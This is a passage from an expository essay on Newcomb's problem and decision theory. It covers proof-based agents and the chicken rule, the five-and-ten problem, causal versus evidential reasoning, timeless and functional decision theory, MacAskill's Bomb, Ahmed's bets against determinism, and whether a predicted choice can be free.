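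In Slepnev's version, the Predictor fills the boxes by running the agent's own program, A. The agent reasons in a formal system S, with the help of an imaginary device that can tell whether any given statement has a proof in S. It has three steps:

1. If S proves that A won't do some act, do that act.
2. Otherwise, for each act, find a payoff such that S proves "if A does this act, the payoff is this much".
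3. Do the act with the highest payoff found.

Assume that S is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Then step 1 never applies, because a proof that A won't do an act would make A do it, and S would have proved something false. S can prove from the code of the universe program that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. If S also proved a second figure for one-boxing, say $42, the two figures would imply that A doesn't take one box, and S can't prove that. A therefore finds only one figure for each act, and takes one box. A two-boxer will point out that the figures let the contents of the box vary with the act, as they did when R stood for the program that two robots share.

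The rule makes the agent a counterpredictive device towards its own proofs, because it would act against any proof of what it will do. A sound system can't prove what the agent will do, since the agent's action would then make the proof false. So unlike the box with two lights, the agent never has to defy a forecast.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, asked whether a less peculiar rule would work. In this model, the agent goes through the possible payoffs of each act in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It knows that order, and this turns out to be dangerous, since it lets the agent move from "a spurious proof exists" to "I will find the spurious proof first". Here is what Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies for the two bills, if the agent breaks ties in favour of the $10:

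| First payoff tested for taking the $5 | First payoff tested for taking the $10 | Payoffs recorded for the $5 and the $10 | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | $5 and $0 | $5 |
| $0 | $0 | $0 and $10 | $10 |
| Infinite | Infinite | $5 and $10 | $10 |

In the second row, the agent makes the right choice but has a spurious figure for the $5. In the third, it first tests whether each act would yield an infinite payoff. It could prove this of an act only if it had already proved that it wouldn't do that act, and it would then do it. This is the chicken rule in another form. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for agents of this kind, testing every act first for an infinite payoff, or for the highest possible one, is the only search order that guarantees the best result whatever the payoffs are.

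Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfactory, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. An agent able to rewrite its code might not keep the rule. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to probabilities, because an agent that immediately does any act to which it assigns probability zero may only raise that probability to something infinitely small. No computer could contain the device in Slepnev's version, though versions with limited proof searches exist.

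### The chicken rule and McDermott's robot

McDermott wanted a robot to model its own decision as exempt from causes, but still to model the effects of each act. The chicken rule puts Slepnev's agent in the same position, since it can prove what one-boxing and two-boxing would yield but not which it will do. McDermott's reason for the exemption was that a robot couldn't represent the causes of its own choice without a regress. The five-and-ten problem provides a better reason, because the agent in it can prove what it will do and does worse as a result.

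The rule also avoids the charge that freedom in McDermott's sense rests on a false belief. His robot wrongly believes that it is exempt from causal laws. Slepnev's agent has its complete code and no false belief about itself, but it can't prove one true statement about its behaviour. An observer who assumes that S is sound can prove that the agent takes one box, so its act is no less determined than the robot's.

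In another respect, the chicken rule is stricter than anything McDermott asked for. He let a robot have excellent evidence about its own act as long as it went on deciding. The chicken rule doesn't allow a proof of the act at all, so it enforces, for proofs, the weak form of the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. Good choices don't always require this, since a person can know that she will take the $10 and still choose well. Nesov, commenting on Slepnev's 2011 post, wondered whether an agent could decide to make itself incomprehensible to itself, and described this as "formalization of free will by an act of then-mysterious free will". This describes how the agent keeps its options open from its own point of view, but the proof doesn't address whether that amounts to freedom.

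### Acting at random now and then

A milder repair, called epsilon-exploration, has the agent take each available act with at least a small probability. No act then has probability zero, and an agent that faces many similar choices gathers real evidence about acts it would normally avoid. If it takes the $5 once in every hundred choices, it loses an average of five cents a choice.

The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to act at random. If it could, it might treat those occasions as special and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest making the agent switch to another action whenever it becomes too confident of what it will do, which is close to the chicken rule.

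The larger problem is that an unexpected act can have different results from the same act done regularly. In their example, someone who explores in this way applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's code. A single random theft may go unforeseen and pay well, but anyone disposed to steal won't get the job. An agent that learns from its random thefts will wrongly conclude that a policy of stealing pays.

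The same thing happens with Newcomb's boxes. Suppose an agent usually takes one box, and the Predictor foresees its usual act but not its random departures. When the agent randomly takes both boxes, it gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. It learns that two-boxing pays better and makes that its habit, so the Predictor starts leaving the opaque box empty. The agent now gets $1,000 for taking both boxes and nothing when it occasionally takes one, so it never changes back. This is Jeffrey's test of ratifiability carried out by trial and error, with the random act in place of the last-moment change of mind. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that agents which learn the values of their acts can settle only on ratifiable policies in such environments.

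In the comments on Slepnev's 2011 post, one participant hoped to avoid this by imagining that each copy of the agent has a small chance of being replaced by a program that acts randomly. Another replied that this works only if the agent and the Predictor's copy act randomly together. If only the agent acts randomly and happens to take one box, the Predictor will still have forecast two-boxing, so the box will be empty.

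### Uncertainty about logical facts

Another suggestion is that a realistic agent never knows for certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this uncertainty ensures that conditional probabilities are defined, but not that they are reasonable. They imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. In that case it would be insane and many other things would go wrong, so the agent concludes that going right has terrible consequences and goes left. If this is its only reason for going left, its uncertainty has not helped it.

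An agent can also be uncertain about what follows logically from what it knows. It may have the code that determines its choice without having worked out what the code implies, just as a person can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing the product of two large numbers. A theory of logical uncertainty assigns probabilities to unproved statements. One method, logical induction, sets these probabilities through an imaginary market where traders bet on mathematical claims and lose influence if their bets keep failing.

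*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how the five-and-ten problem can return in this market. A trader bets that a certain act would turn out badly. If the bets move the agent's probabilities far enough, the agent avoids the act and nobody finds out what it would have yielded, so the trader loses no money and can do the same in the next round. The paper considers random exploration as a remedy, which forces the market to settle some of these bets but brings back the security guard's difficulty.

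*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* proposes another approach, in which the agent reasons about copies of itself that differ only in taking a given act immediately at this decision. That gives the right answer for the two bills. In Newcomb's problem, whether the agent takes one box or two depends on whether we also change the program that the Predictor runs.

### When the agent can simulate the Predictor

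A Predictor that simulates the agent needs more computing power than the agent. In 2010 the artificial-intelligence researcher Gary Drescher proposed a case in which the agent has more. The Predictor can't simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much the agent can compute. The agent can run the Predictor's whole program before choosing. Suppose the agent follows updateless decision theory.

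1. The agent simulates the Predictor and learns the forecast, and so knows what is in the opaque box.
2. Since it is certain of the contents, it remains certain of them whichever act it considers.
3. With the contents fixed, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both boxes whatever the forecast was.
4. The Predictor can follow lines 1 to 3 without a simulation. It predicts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.
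5. The agent's simulation correctly shows this forecast, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

An agent with the same decision theory but too little computing power to simulate the Predictor would still treat the forecast as depending on its own choice. It would take one box, and a Predictor that understood this would fill it, so the agent would end up with $999,000 more than one that can simulate the Predictor.

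The simulating agent is in much the same position as the chooser who sees both boxes through glass and always takes both, except that it found out the contents by calculation. The chicken rule shows why it is difficult for the agent to know the forecast and still treat its act and the forecast as linked. If a system proved both that the forecast is "two boxes" and that the forecast is correct, it would have proved that the agent won't take one box. An agent following the rule would then take one box, and the system would have proved something false. So an agent that follows the rule and uses a sound system can prove what the forecast is or that it will be right, but not both.

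Formal versions of the case suggest that trust matters as well as computing power. Suppose the Predictor reasons from strong axioms for a limited time, while the agent reasons from weaker axioms with no time limit. The agent can work out the forecast, but it can't prove that the Predictor's axioms are consistent, so it can't prove that the forecast will match its act. It takes both boxes and gets $1,000. If their positions are swapped, the agent has the stronger axioms and the limited time, and it can prove that the Predictor's axioms are sound. It can then prove that the million is there if and only if it takes one box, so it takes one. One could defend the first agent's choice because it couldn't prove that the Predictor was reliable, but it still misses out on the million.

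The agent might do better by deciding before it runs the simulation. If it commits early to taking one box, even a weak Predictor can find a short proof that it will do so. It is hard to state a general rule for when to stop thinking, because more thought helps in most problems.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that the weaker party can exploit its opponent's foresight. Two players each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives his own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A person who knows only that the opponent is an excellent predictor writes 9. The opponent foresees this, and its best response is to write 1.

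People dispute whether Drescher's problem is a fair test of a decision theory, since the Predictor seems to penalise the agent for how it thinks as well as for what it does. A comment in *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* defends the problem by imagining a long series of rounds, in which the Predictor learns from the earlier ones by logical induction. If the agent keeps taking one box, the Predictor learns to expect this, however much computing power the agent has. This makes the problem look fairer, because the agent's record now determines its reward. But it doesn't give the agent a new reason to leave the extra $1,000 in the last round, when it already knows the box is full.

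The newest work compares policies, or rules for how to act, instead of single acts. In a 2026 paper by Aryal and colleagues, the agent works out the worst result each policy could have under any of a set of hypotheses, then chooses the policy whose worst result is best. This approach, called infra-Bayesianism, allows for an environment that responds to the agent's policy, as a Predictor does. They report that their agent chooses the best strategy in Newcomb's problem and earns more than agents using classical decision theories. The program is a proof of concept for simple problems with finitely many outcomes. It doesn't have to prove anything about its own code to compare policies, so its success in Newcomb's problem doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem.

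## The choice as one link in a causal chain

In formal logic, once it is settled that an agent won't take the $10, "if I take the $10" implies any conclusion. This misled the agents that reason by proof. Causal models replace the logical "if" with a procedure for working out what would follow from an act. Using this procedure requires deciding how to treat the act's own causes, and the two answers to Newcomb's problem come from treating those causes differently.

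### Conditioning on a choice and setting it

A causal graph of Newcomb's problem starts with an earlier state of the agent, such as her habits of thought when the Predictor examined her. One arrow runs from this state to the forecast, because the Predictor bases the forecast on it, and another runs to the choice, because her habits of thought influence what she does. A third runs from the forecast to the contents of the opaque box. No arrow directly connects the choice and the forecast, since the agent acts too late to affect the forecast and doesn't know what it was.

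Suppose that half the population is in a state that inclines them to take one box, and the other half is in a state that inclines them to take both. People follow their inclination 90 percent of the time. The Predictor always detects the inclination and puts the million in the opaque box for everyone inclined to take one. If an agent takes one box, how likely is it to contain the million?

She can treat the act as a piece of news, which is called conditioning. Nine out of ten one-boxers have the one-boxing inclination, so

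P(million | one box) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Or she can treat the act as an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. To model this, she deletes the arrow from the earlier state to the choice, writes in "one box", and leaves the rest of the graph alone. The act now tells her nothing about the state, which keeps its original probability of one half. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

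P(million | do(one box)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

A barometer shows the same difference. A falling needle is a good reason to expect a storm, but not if someone has pushed it down with a finger, because then the finger caused the reading instead of air pressure.

| | P(million) with one box | P(million) with two | Value of one box | Value of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
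| Setting the act by intervention | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

Conditioning on the choice gives the evidential recommendation, and intervening on it gives the causal one. *Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith 2021) describes these operations as two kinds of "if". All the figures in the table come from the same graph, so evidential and causal decision theorists can agree fully about how the Predictor works.

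### Whether a decision is an intervention

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested in 1994 that causal and evidential decision theorists can both choose by conditioning on the act, but disagree on the factual question of whether a decision is an intervention. The causal decision theorist thinks it is, and that it breaks the causal link from the agent's earlier state to the act, so conditioning on the act leaves the probability of the million unchanged. The evidential decision theorist thinks the link stays in place.

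If that is the disagreement, the Predictor's record seems to support the one-boxers' view. If everyone in the example had chosen by an intervention unconnected with their inclinations, the Predictor would have been right only half the time.

Medical research gives another reason to doubt that decisions are interventions. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that researchers use a coin or a pseudo-random program, rather than a doctor's judgement, to decide which patients get a drug, because a doctor responds to signs of illness that also affect recovery. The coin has causes too, but they have nothing to do with the patients' health. An agent facing the Predictor resembles the doctor, because the Predictor examined the same things that influence her choice.

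Yudkowsky also imagines Bob, a causal decision theorist who watches a thousand games. Whenever a player takes one box, Bob correctly expects it to be full. But on his own turn, he treats the box's contents as unconnected to his choice. Yudkowsky objects that Bob has abandoned a successful model for one in which he is a special case.

Bob can reply that his choice has the same sort of causes as everyone else's, and that he deletes the arrow only to measure what the act itself contributes. Similarly, a doctor testing whether a drug works deletes the arrow from illness to treatment without believing that patients take drugs for no reason. Meek and Glymour's proposal therefore fits people who think of a choice as a break in the causal chain, as McDermott's robot does when it exempts its own act from causality. Other two-boxers think the chain is unbroken. Their dispute is about which calculation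 should guide a choice, and no further fact about the Predictor would settle it.

### One-boxers and two-boxers as players of different games

Wolpert and Benford's claim that the two sides are playing different games also depends on how one draws the graph. Theirs has only two variables, the forecast g and the choice y, and there are two ways to write their joint probability:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

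P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

Wolpert and Benford call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. The first equation describes Fearful's game, as though the choice affected the forecast. The second describes Realist's game, in which neither directly affects the other.

Their proof that nobody can play both games is short. Let the Predictor be right with probability α about each choice, and let the chooser take both boxes with probability z. If the choice is independent of the forecast, the odds of two-boxing must be the same after either forecast:

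αz / [(1 − α)(1 − z)] = (1 − α)z / [α(1 − z)].

Unless z is 0 or 1, this requires α² = (1 − α)², so α must be one half. If the Predictor is more accurate than a coin flip, a chooser whose act is at all uncertain cannot be playing Realist's game. Wolpert and Benford conclude that perfect prediction is irrelevant to the paradox. They conclude that the order of events is irrelevant too, because their formulas contain no times. The "Predictor" could look at the choice after the chooser has made it, and Realist would then have to believe that he could hide his choice from someone watching him.

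Neither game allows for a common cause. In the example with the inclinations, the choice and the forecast are correlated, but setting the choice by intervention doesn't change the forecast, which is enough for the two-boxer's argument. If the Predictor instead filled the box after watching the choice, the choice would causally affect the money in the box, and causal decision theorists would take one box.

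### Adding the agent's reasons to the graph

Spohn argues that causal decision theorists should take one box in the ordinary problem too. An ordinary decision model leaves out the causes of the act, in keeping with his 1977 view that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for her options. His 2012 paper, *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, uses what he calls a reflexive decision model, which includes those causes. One node represents the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions that lead her to act.

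In Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision situation causes both her act and the forecast, because the Predictor detects that situation. The agent can then ask which decision situation has the best effects. One that leads her to take a single box also causes the Predictor to put the million in it, so she has a causal reason to prefer that situation and to act on it.

Spohn applies this reasoning to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to be paid, so by the afternoon drinking seems pointless. But if you foresee this, you will find it hard to form the intention. Spohn thinks it is rational to drink.

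Spohn's argument for one-boxing works only if the agent's decision situation exists before the forecast, as he thinks it does. If the agent makes up her mind in the room, as Neal thinks people sometimes do, the reasons she acts on arise after the forecast and can't have caused it. She can wish she had been different before the forecast, but that doesn't give her a causal reason to leave $1,000 behind. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to an ordinary causal graph.

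Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, adds a different node to the causal graph, for the decision theory that the agent follows. This node has an arrow to the act and may also have one to the forecast, since the Predictor might detect eye movements, body language or neural activity that depend on the theory. Sjölander then asks which theory a policymaker should teach a population, which amounts to intervening on the theory instead of the act.

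If a theory affects people's payoffs only through what they do, and their beliefs are correct, teaching causal decision theory never gives a worse average result than teaching evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, the arrow from the theory to the forecast can change this. Let Δ be the amount by which teaching the causal theory instead of the evidential one raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast. On average, the causal decision theorists' advantage is

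$1,000 − Δ × $1,000,000.

The causal decision theorists leave with more money if Δ is less than 0.001. If the Predictor uses only birthplace and brain volume, which the lessons don't affect, Δ is zero and the causal decision theorists leave with $1,000 more. If the Predictor can read people's decision theory perfectly from their brains, Δ is one and they leave with $999,000 less.

Evidential decision theory also has a threshold of 0.001, but it applies to the difference between the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing. That difference can be large even if the correlation comes entirely from birthplace. In that case, the theory recommends one-boxing, but teaching it to everyone would make them poorer.

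Choosing at random can do slightly better than following either theory. For example, if the predictor forecasts two-boxing with a probability equal to the square of the agent's probability of taking both boxes, the best policy is to take both one time in 2,000. That earns an average of 25 cents more than always taking one box.

Sjölander gives a clear answer about education, but someone already in the room can't change which theory the Predictor detected. A two-boxer can therefore accept all these figures, take both boxes, and regret only her education.

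### One computation in two places

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory is meant to give the person in the room a reason to take one box. His argument starts with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, each about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both machines completely, and you know the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, but you haven't worked out which.

If your causal graph contained only physical causes, the two machines' displays would be independent for you once you knew the full state of both machines. You would then give a probability of one quarter to the Mongolian machine showing 669,186 while the one on Neptune shows 669,168. That is far too high, because both machines are doing the same calculation. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the calculation, with an arrow to each display. The node represents your uncertainty about what follows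 from facts you already have, not a physical cause.

He then applies this to Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. At seven o'clock the experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings, run the copy to see what it chooses, and fill the box accordingly. Andy chooses at eight. A node for the output of Andy's decision procedure has one arrow to the copy's choice and one to Andy's. Timeless decision theory evaluates each option by setting this node, and the physical act follows from it. If the output is "one box", the copy takes one box, the experimenters put in the million, and Andy takes one box an hour later. If it is "both boxes", Andy gets $1,000. Andy therefore takes one box, although nothing he does at eight affects what happened at seven.

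The theory doesn't make every correlation a reason to act. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, a gene tends to make people chew gum and also to die of throat abscesses, while the gum itself gives some protection:

| | Die if they chew gum | Die if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| People with the gene | 89% | 99% |
| People without it | 8% | 11% |

The output of the agent's decision procedure doesn't affect who has the gene, so the theory recommends chewing gum, as causal decision theory does. Many two-boxers think that Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Yudkowsky points out that even a causal decision theorist would treat the two problems differently if she could commit herself beforehand. She would bind herself to take one box, because that would cause the Predictor to fill it, but she would have no reason to bind herself to avoid gum.

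This difference depends on the Predictor responding to how she decides. If it used only her birthplace, binding herself wouldn't help, and the box would be like the gene. Timeless decision theory therefore supports one-boxing against only some of the Predictors accurate enough to trouble evidential and causal decision theorists.

Carlsmith's strongest case uses two copies of a deterministic program instead of a Predictor. Each copy cares only about its own money, and experimenters place them far apart with exactly the same inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. Causal decision theory recommends taking the $1,000, since neither copy can causally affect the other. Carlsmith calls this "totally crazy". Whatever one copy does, such as writing on a whiteboard, the other does too, so each can get a million by sending a million. He thinks each copy controls what the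 other does without causing it.

A reader of the essay objected that if the program is in fact going to keep the money, "if it had sent the money" assumes a contradiction. From that contradiction, one can prove both that its twin would have sent the money and that its twin would have kept it. The five-and-ten problem has the same difficulty. If it is impossible for the twins to choose differently from each other, it is also impossible for them to make any joint choice other than the one they will make.

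Yudkowsky accepts that every option except the one the agent will choose describes a logically impossible world, but replies that the agent doesn't yet know which worlds are impossible. She does already know that two faithful runs of the same computation can't give different results, so she shouldn't base her choice on a world where they do. This difference helps explain why defecting against an exact copy seems so strange. It doesn't refute causal decision theorists who delete the arrow only to measure effects, since they never claimed that the resulting world was possible.

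In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares replaced timeless decision theory with functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should choose as though she were setting the output of the function her decision procedure computes, everywhere that function is computed. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* uses a calculator to explain the link between these computations. If you predict that it will show 76 for 34 + 42, your prediction and its display both depend on the addition function, though neither influences the other. In Schwarz's description, the agent asks what would happen if an option were the right choice according to functional decision theory, whereas under causal decision theory she asks what would happen if she chose it.

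It can be hard to tell whether two systems compute the same function. A perfect simulation of Andy clearly does what Andy does, but a friend who knows his habits may predict him correctly by quite different steps. According to *Functional Decision Theory*, a critic's essay, no more than a handful of academic decision theorists accept the theory.

### MacAskill's Bomb

The best-known objection to functional decision theory comes from the philosopher William MacAskill. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he defends a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one.

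You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A Predictor, long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would take. It put the bomb in Left if it expected you to take Right, and nothing there if it expected you to take Left. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion forecasts. It left a note saying it expected you to take Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn or copy what you do.

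Functional decision theory recommends taking Left. Compare two policies for someone who hasn't yet looked:

- Taking Right on seeing a bomb costs $100 almost every time, because the Predictor foresees it and plants the bomb.
- Taking Left on seeing a bomb costs nothing almost every time, because the Predictor foresees it and leaves the box empty. Once in a trillion trillion times, it is fatal.

The Left policy does better on average unless the agent values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. But she is choosing after she has seen the bomb, when taking Left means giving up her life to save $100.

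Defenders of the theory answer that MacAskill has picked the one case in a trillion trillion where a good policy fails. They compare his argument to recommending a lottery ticket because it wins in the story. An agent disposed to take Left will almost never see a bomb, and avoids the $100 that everyone else pays.

The comparison with the lottery is weak because a ticket buyer has to decide before the draw, whereas the agent in Bomb already knows the result and can still take Right. The defenders' figures show that a disposition to take Left would be good to have, because it does well on average across cases. MacAskill's objection is about what she should do now, in a case where taking Left will kill her.

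They have a better point about what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, which costs nothing, and the Predictor would have left the box empty. A bomb would then prove that something had gone wrong, and a supporter of functional decision theory could take Right. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* rules this out by specifying that the Predictor forecast how the chooser would respond to seeing a bomb. Neal's suggestion that the chooser may herself be the simulation doesn't justify taking Left either. If she thinks there is an even chance of that, taking Left carries a one-in-two chance of a real death to save the original $100.

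Carlsmith doesn't regard violations of Guaranteed Payoffs as a decisive objection to a decision theory. He suspects that any attractive alternative to causal decision theory will sometimes require people to follow a policy they would have chosen before learning what they now know. But he finds it extremely unclear how much of their knowledge they should set aside, and in Bomb the agent's life depends on the answer.

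### Bets on the past and on the laws

Causal decision theory has its own difficulty with agents whose choices have causes. Ahmed showed this with two kinds of bet that involve no Predictor. In his bet on the past, the agent is certain that determinism is true and must accept one of two bets on a proposition P.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

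P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2 now. Her choice can't affect the past, and Bet 1 is better by $9 whether P is true or false, so causal decision theory seems to recommend Bet 1. But she knows before she chooses that if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, and that if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1.

A causal decision theorist could say that if the agent had taken the other bet, the past would have been different. This gives the right answer in the betting case, but it conflicts with her reasoning in Newcomb's problem, where she took both boxes because she held everything before the choice fixed. If the past would have been different, the forecast might have been too.

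Lewis held instead that if a deterministic agent had acted otherwise, nearly all of the past would have been the same, but a small miracle would have violated the actual laws. Ahmed uses this view in his bets on the laws. In a simple version, the agent is almost certain that L, a deterministic theory of physics, is true. She can bet for L and win $10 if it is true, or bet against it and win $11 if it is false.

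- If the past and L determine that she will bet for L, she will win $10. Had she bet against L with the same past, L would have been false, and she would have won $11.
- If they determine that she will bet against L, she will win nothing. Had she bet for L with the same past, L would have been false, and she would again have won nothing.

Betting against L therefore looks at least as good in each case and better in one, and it is also better if L is false. So the agent should apparently bet against a theory she is almost certain is true, to gain an extra dollar. A deterministic agent has to suppose that if she had acted otherwise, either the past or the laws would have been different, and whichever she supposes, there is a bet that exploits it.

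A common reply is that a deliberator must treat her act as open, so she can't reason from propositions that already settle what she will do. P is such a proposition, because if it is true, she takes Bet 2. Nobody can therefore win the $10 that the table lists for taking Bet 1 when P is true. The argument for Bet 1 relies on that prize, and the reply is right to reject it. But refusing to call this a decision problem leaves the agent without advice, even though she still has to accept one of the bets and Bet 2 is plainly the one that pays.

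One-boxers can also ask why a nearly impossible prize should count if an impossible one shouldn't. When the Predictor is almost always right, the $1,001,000 in Newcomb's problem is almost impossible to win. Causal decision theorists can answer that a forecast, unlike P, doesn't logically imply the act. Someone who takes both boxes after a forecast of one-boxing is lucky, but her case involves no contradiction. This answer becomes less convincing as the Predictor's error rate approaches zero.

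In 2021 Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson proposed a "selective" causal decision theory, which separates the counterfactuals that matter to deliberation from those that don't. The impossible $10 then no longer counts in favour of Bet 1. In 2022 Adam Elga, himself a causal decision theorist, proved a result that limits such repairs. If a theory evaluates an act, as many do, by supposing that the agent does it and averaging over the results, it cannot always recommend both affirming a deterministic theory that the agent is confident is true and taking both boxes when that option causally dominates. A causal decision theorist has to give up one of these recommendations or find another way to evaluate acts.

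### Why a caused choice is not an idle one

An agent who believes that the past has already settled which bet she will take may wonder why she should bother to work out which is better. Ancient philosophers called this line of thought the lazy argument. In Cicero's version, it concerns a sick man:

1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you won't recover, you won't, whether or not you call a doctor.
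3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed that fate governs everything, rejected the first two steps. If you are fated to recover, it may be through a doctor's treatment, and then calling the doctor is fated too, or "co-fated", as he put it. Similarly, we can't say that Milo will wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent, because wrestling requires one.

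Deliberation is usually co-fated with the act in the same way. If determinism is true, the earlier state of the world settles that you will call the doctor, but it does so through your feeling ill, considering what might help and deciding to call. If you were someone who didn't think about it, the same illness would probably have ended differently. The robot beside the bomb would repeat the mistake in the lazy argument if it predicted that it would leave and concluded that it didn't need to decide.

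An agent's thinking is one of the physical processes that produce its decision. Yudkowsky thinks people conclude that physics leaves the agent nothing to determine because they mistakenly picture the two as rival causes. He contrasts determinism with a world where an alien author has written history in advance and hidden machines force events back on course whatever anyone decides. Deliberation would make no difference to the outcome in that world, but determinism alone involves no such machines.

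Chrysippus's reply to the lazy argument doesn't show that one should take one box. Calling a doctor lies on a causal path to recovery, so an intervention that makes a patient call raises the chance of recovery. But an intervention that makes an agent take one box doesn't change the chance that the million is there. A two-boxer can therefore reject the lazy argument and still say that her choice doesn't affect whether the million is there.

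Yudkowsky tries to close this gap with a variant borrowed from Gardner. The second box is transparent and holds a slip of paper with a large number on it. The box pays a million if the number is prime, but the chooser can't tell whether it is. The Predictor has picked a prime if and only if it expected her to take only that box. Gardner remarked that no act of will can make a composite number prime. Yudkowsky agrees, but adds that no act of will can change what we are going to decide either, and we still determine our decisions. He thinks we should likewise say that the chooser determines whether the number is prime. A two-boxer can accept that she determines her decision, because it results from her deliberation. They can still deny that she determines whether the number is prime, because the Predictor picked it based on a forecast made before she began to deliberate.

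## Whether a predicted choice is a free choice

Both sides of the dispute about the prime number assume that the chooser can really choose between one box and two, but they disagree about what that choice determines. Some philosophers reject the assumption. They hold that the chooser has nothing to decide if the forecast is reliable, or that the story of the boxes makes no sense.

### Whether there is anything to choose

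In 1983 Jeffrey called Newcomb's problem "a secular, sci-fi successor to the problems of predestination". Late in life he stopped regarding it as a genuine decision problem, a view that appeared in a book published in 2004, after his death. He compared the problem to Escher's staircase, which climbs without a break and arrives back where it started. He worried that a chooser facing so strong a correlation between her choice and the prediction can't see herself as choosing freely, which is the worry Joyce answered.

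Joyce replies that an agent creates new evidence about her act by making up her mind, which explains how she can still regard the act as her own. Jeffrey's doubt has force only when the Predictor is almost never wrong. Newcomb's problem arises even when the Predictor is right 51 percent of the time, and nobody would doubt that he chooses his own lunch because a colleague can guess which of two dishes he will order 51 percent of the time.

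Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb’s Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, thinks Jeffrey was right and tries to locate the fault exactly. He defends a "no-box" view, on which neither choice is correct because the problem contains a hidden contradiction. He derives it from two lines:

- I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
- The demon predicts whatever I choose.

Together they imply "I choose the opposite of whatever I choose". Slezak compares this to the Liar paradox, "This sentence is not true". In his view, the chooser is playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against herself, but doesn't see this because the demon only reflects her own choice back to her.

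The contradiction follows from the two lines, but the line about choosing the opposite isn't part of Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer takes both boxes after either forecast, so she defies only one of them. A one-boxer expects the Predictor to have foreseen her choice and hopes that it did. Slezak's line describes a counterpredictive device, or the man in Damascus. It also roughly describes the magazine readers who hoped to outwit the Predictor by switching at the last minute, but a chooser need not plan to do this.

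Slezak also denies that an earlier state of the chooser's brain could explain both the forecast and the choice. He argues that the relevant brain state is the one that constitutes the decision, which the Predictor could use only if causes worked backwards. If the Predictor scans an earlier state, the chooser still has time to change her mind, and a reliable Predictor would have allowed for that. He concludes that we should stop looking for a plausible causal story and accept that the link between forecast and choice is supernatural.

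This requirement is too strong, because the earlier state can be a good sign of a decision without being identical to it. Slezak himself describes a demon that is right 95 percent of the time, which allows for some unforeseen changes of mind. Neal's statistical Predictor involves nothing supernatural.

In 2003 the philosophers Stephen Maitzen and Garnett Wilson argued that nobody can understand the problem. Roughly, the Predictor forecasts a choice made in circumstances that include the forecast itself. We can't fully describe the forecast without mentioning a choice made in the light of a forecast of a choice made in the light of a forecast, and so on without end. They concluded that the problem is ill-formed, so it has no solution.

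Slezak thinks they noticed something real but misread it. He takes the regress to be a symptom of circularity, and he thinks people can understand circular sentences. The Liar sentence, for instance, would not trouble anyone if it were meaningless. That seems right, and a circular description need not be infinitely long. Voters can understand a newspaper's announcement that its forecast allows for their reactions to that forecast. Similarly, the chooser can tell which forecast the story is about from the phrase "the forecast of the choice you are now making", without unpacking it further.

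### Foreknowledge and the fixed past

Compatibilists hold that the chooser has a real choice and that a forecast doesn't interfere with it. Augustine made the same point in the 390s, writing about God's knowledge of the future. He argued that foreseeing an event doesn't force it to happen, just as remembering an event doesn't force it to have happened.

Some arguments that a predicted choice can't be free rest on a logical mistake. It is necessarily true that if somebody knows you will take one box, you will take one box. It doesn't follow that you will necessarily take one box. Similarly, if a friend knows that you are sitting down, then you are certainly sitting down, but you can still stand up.

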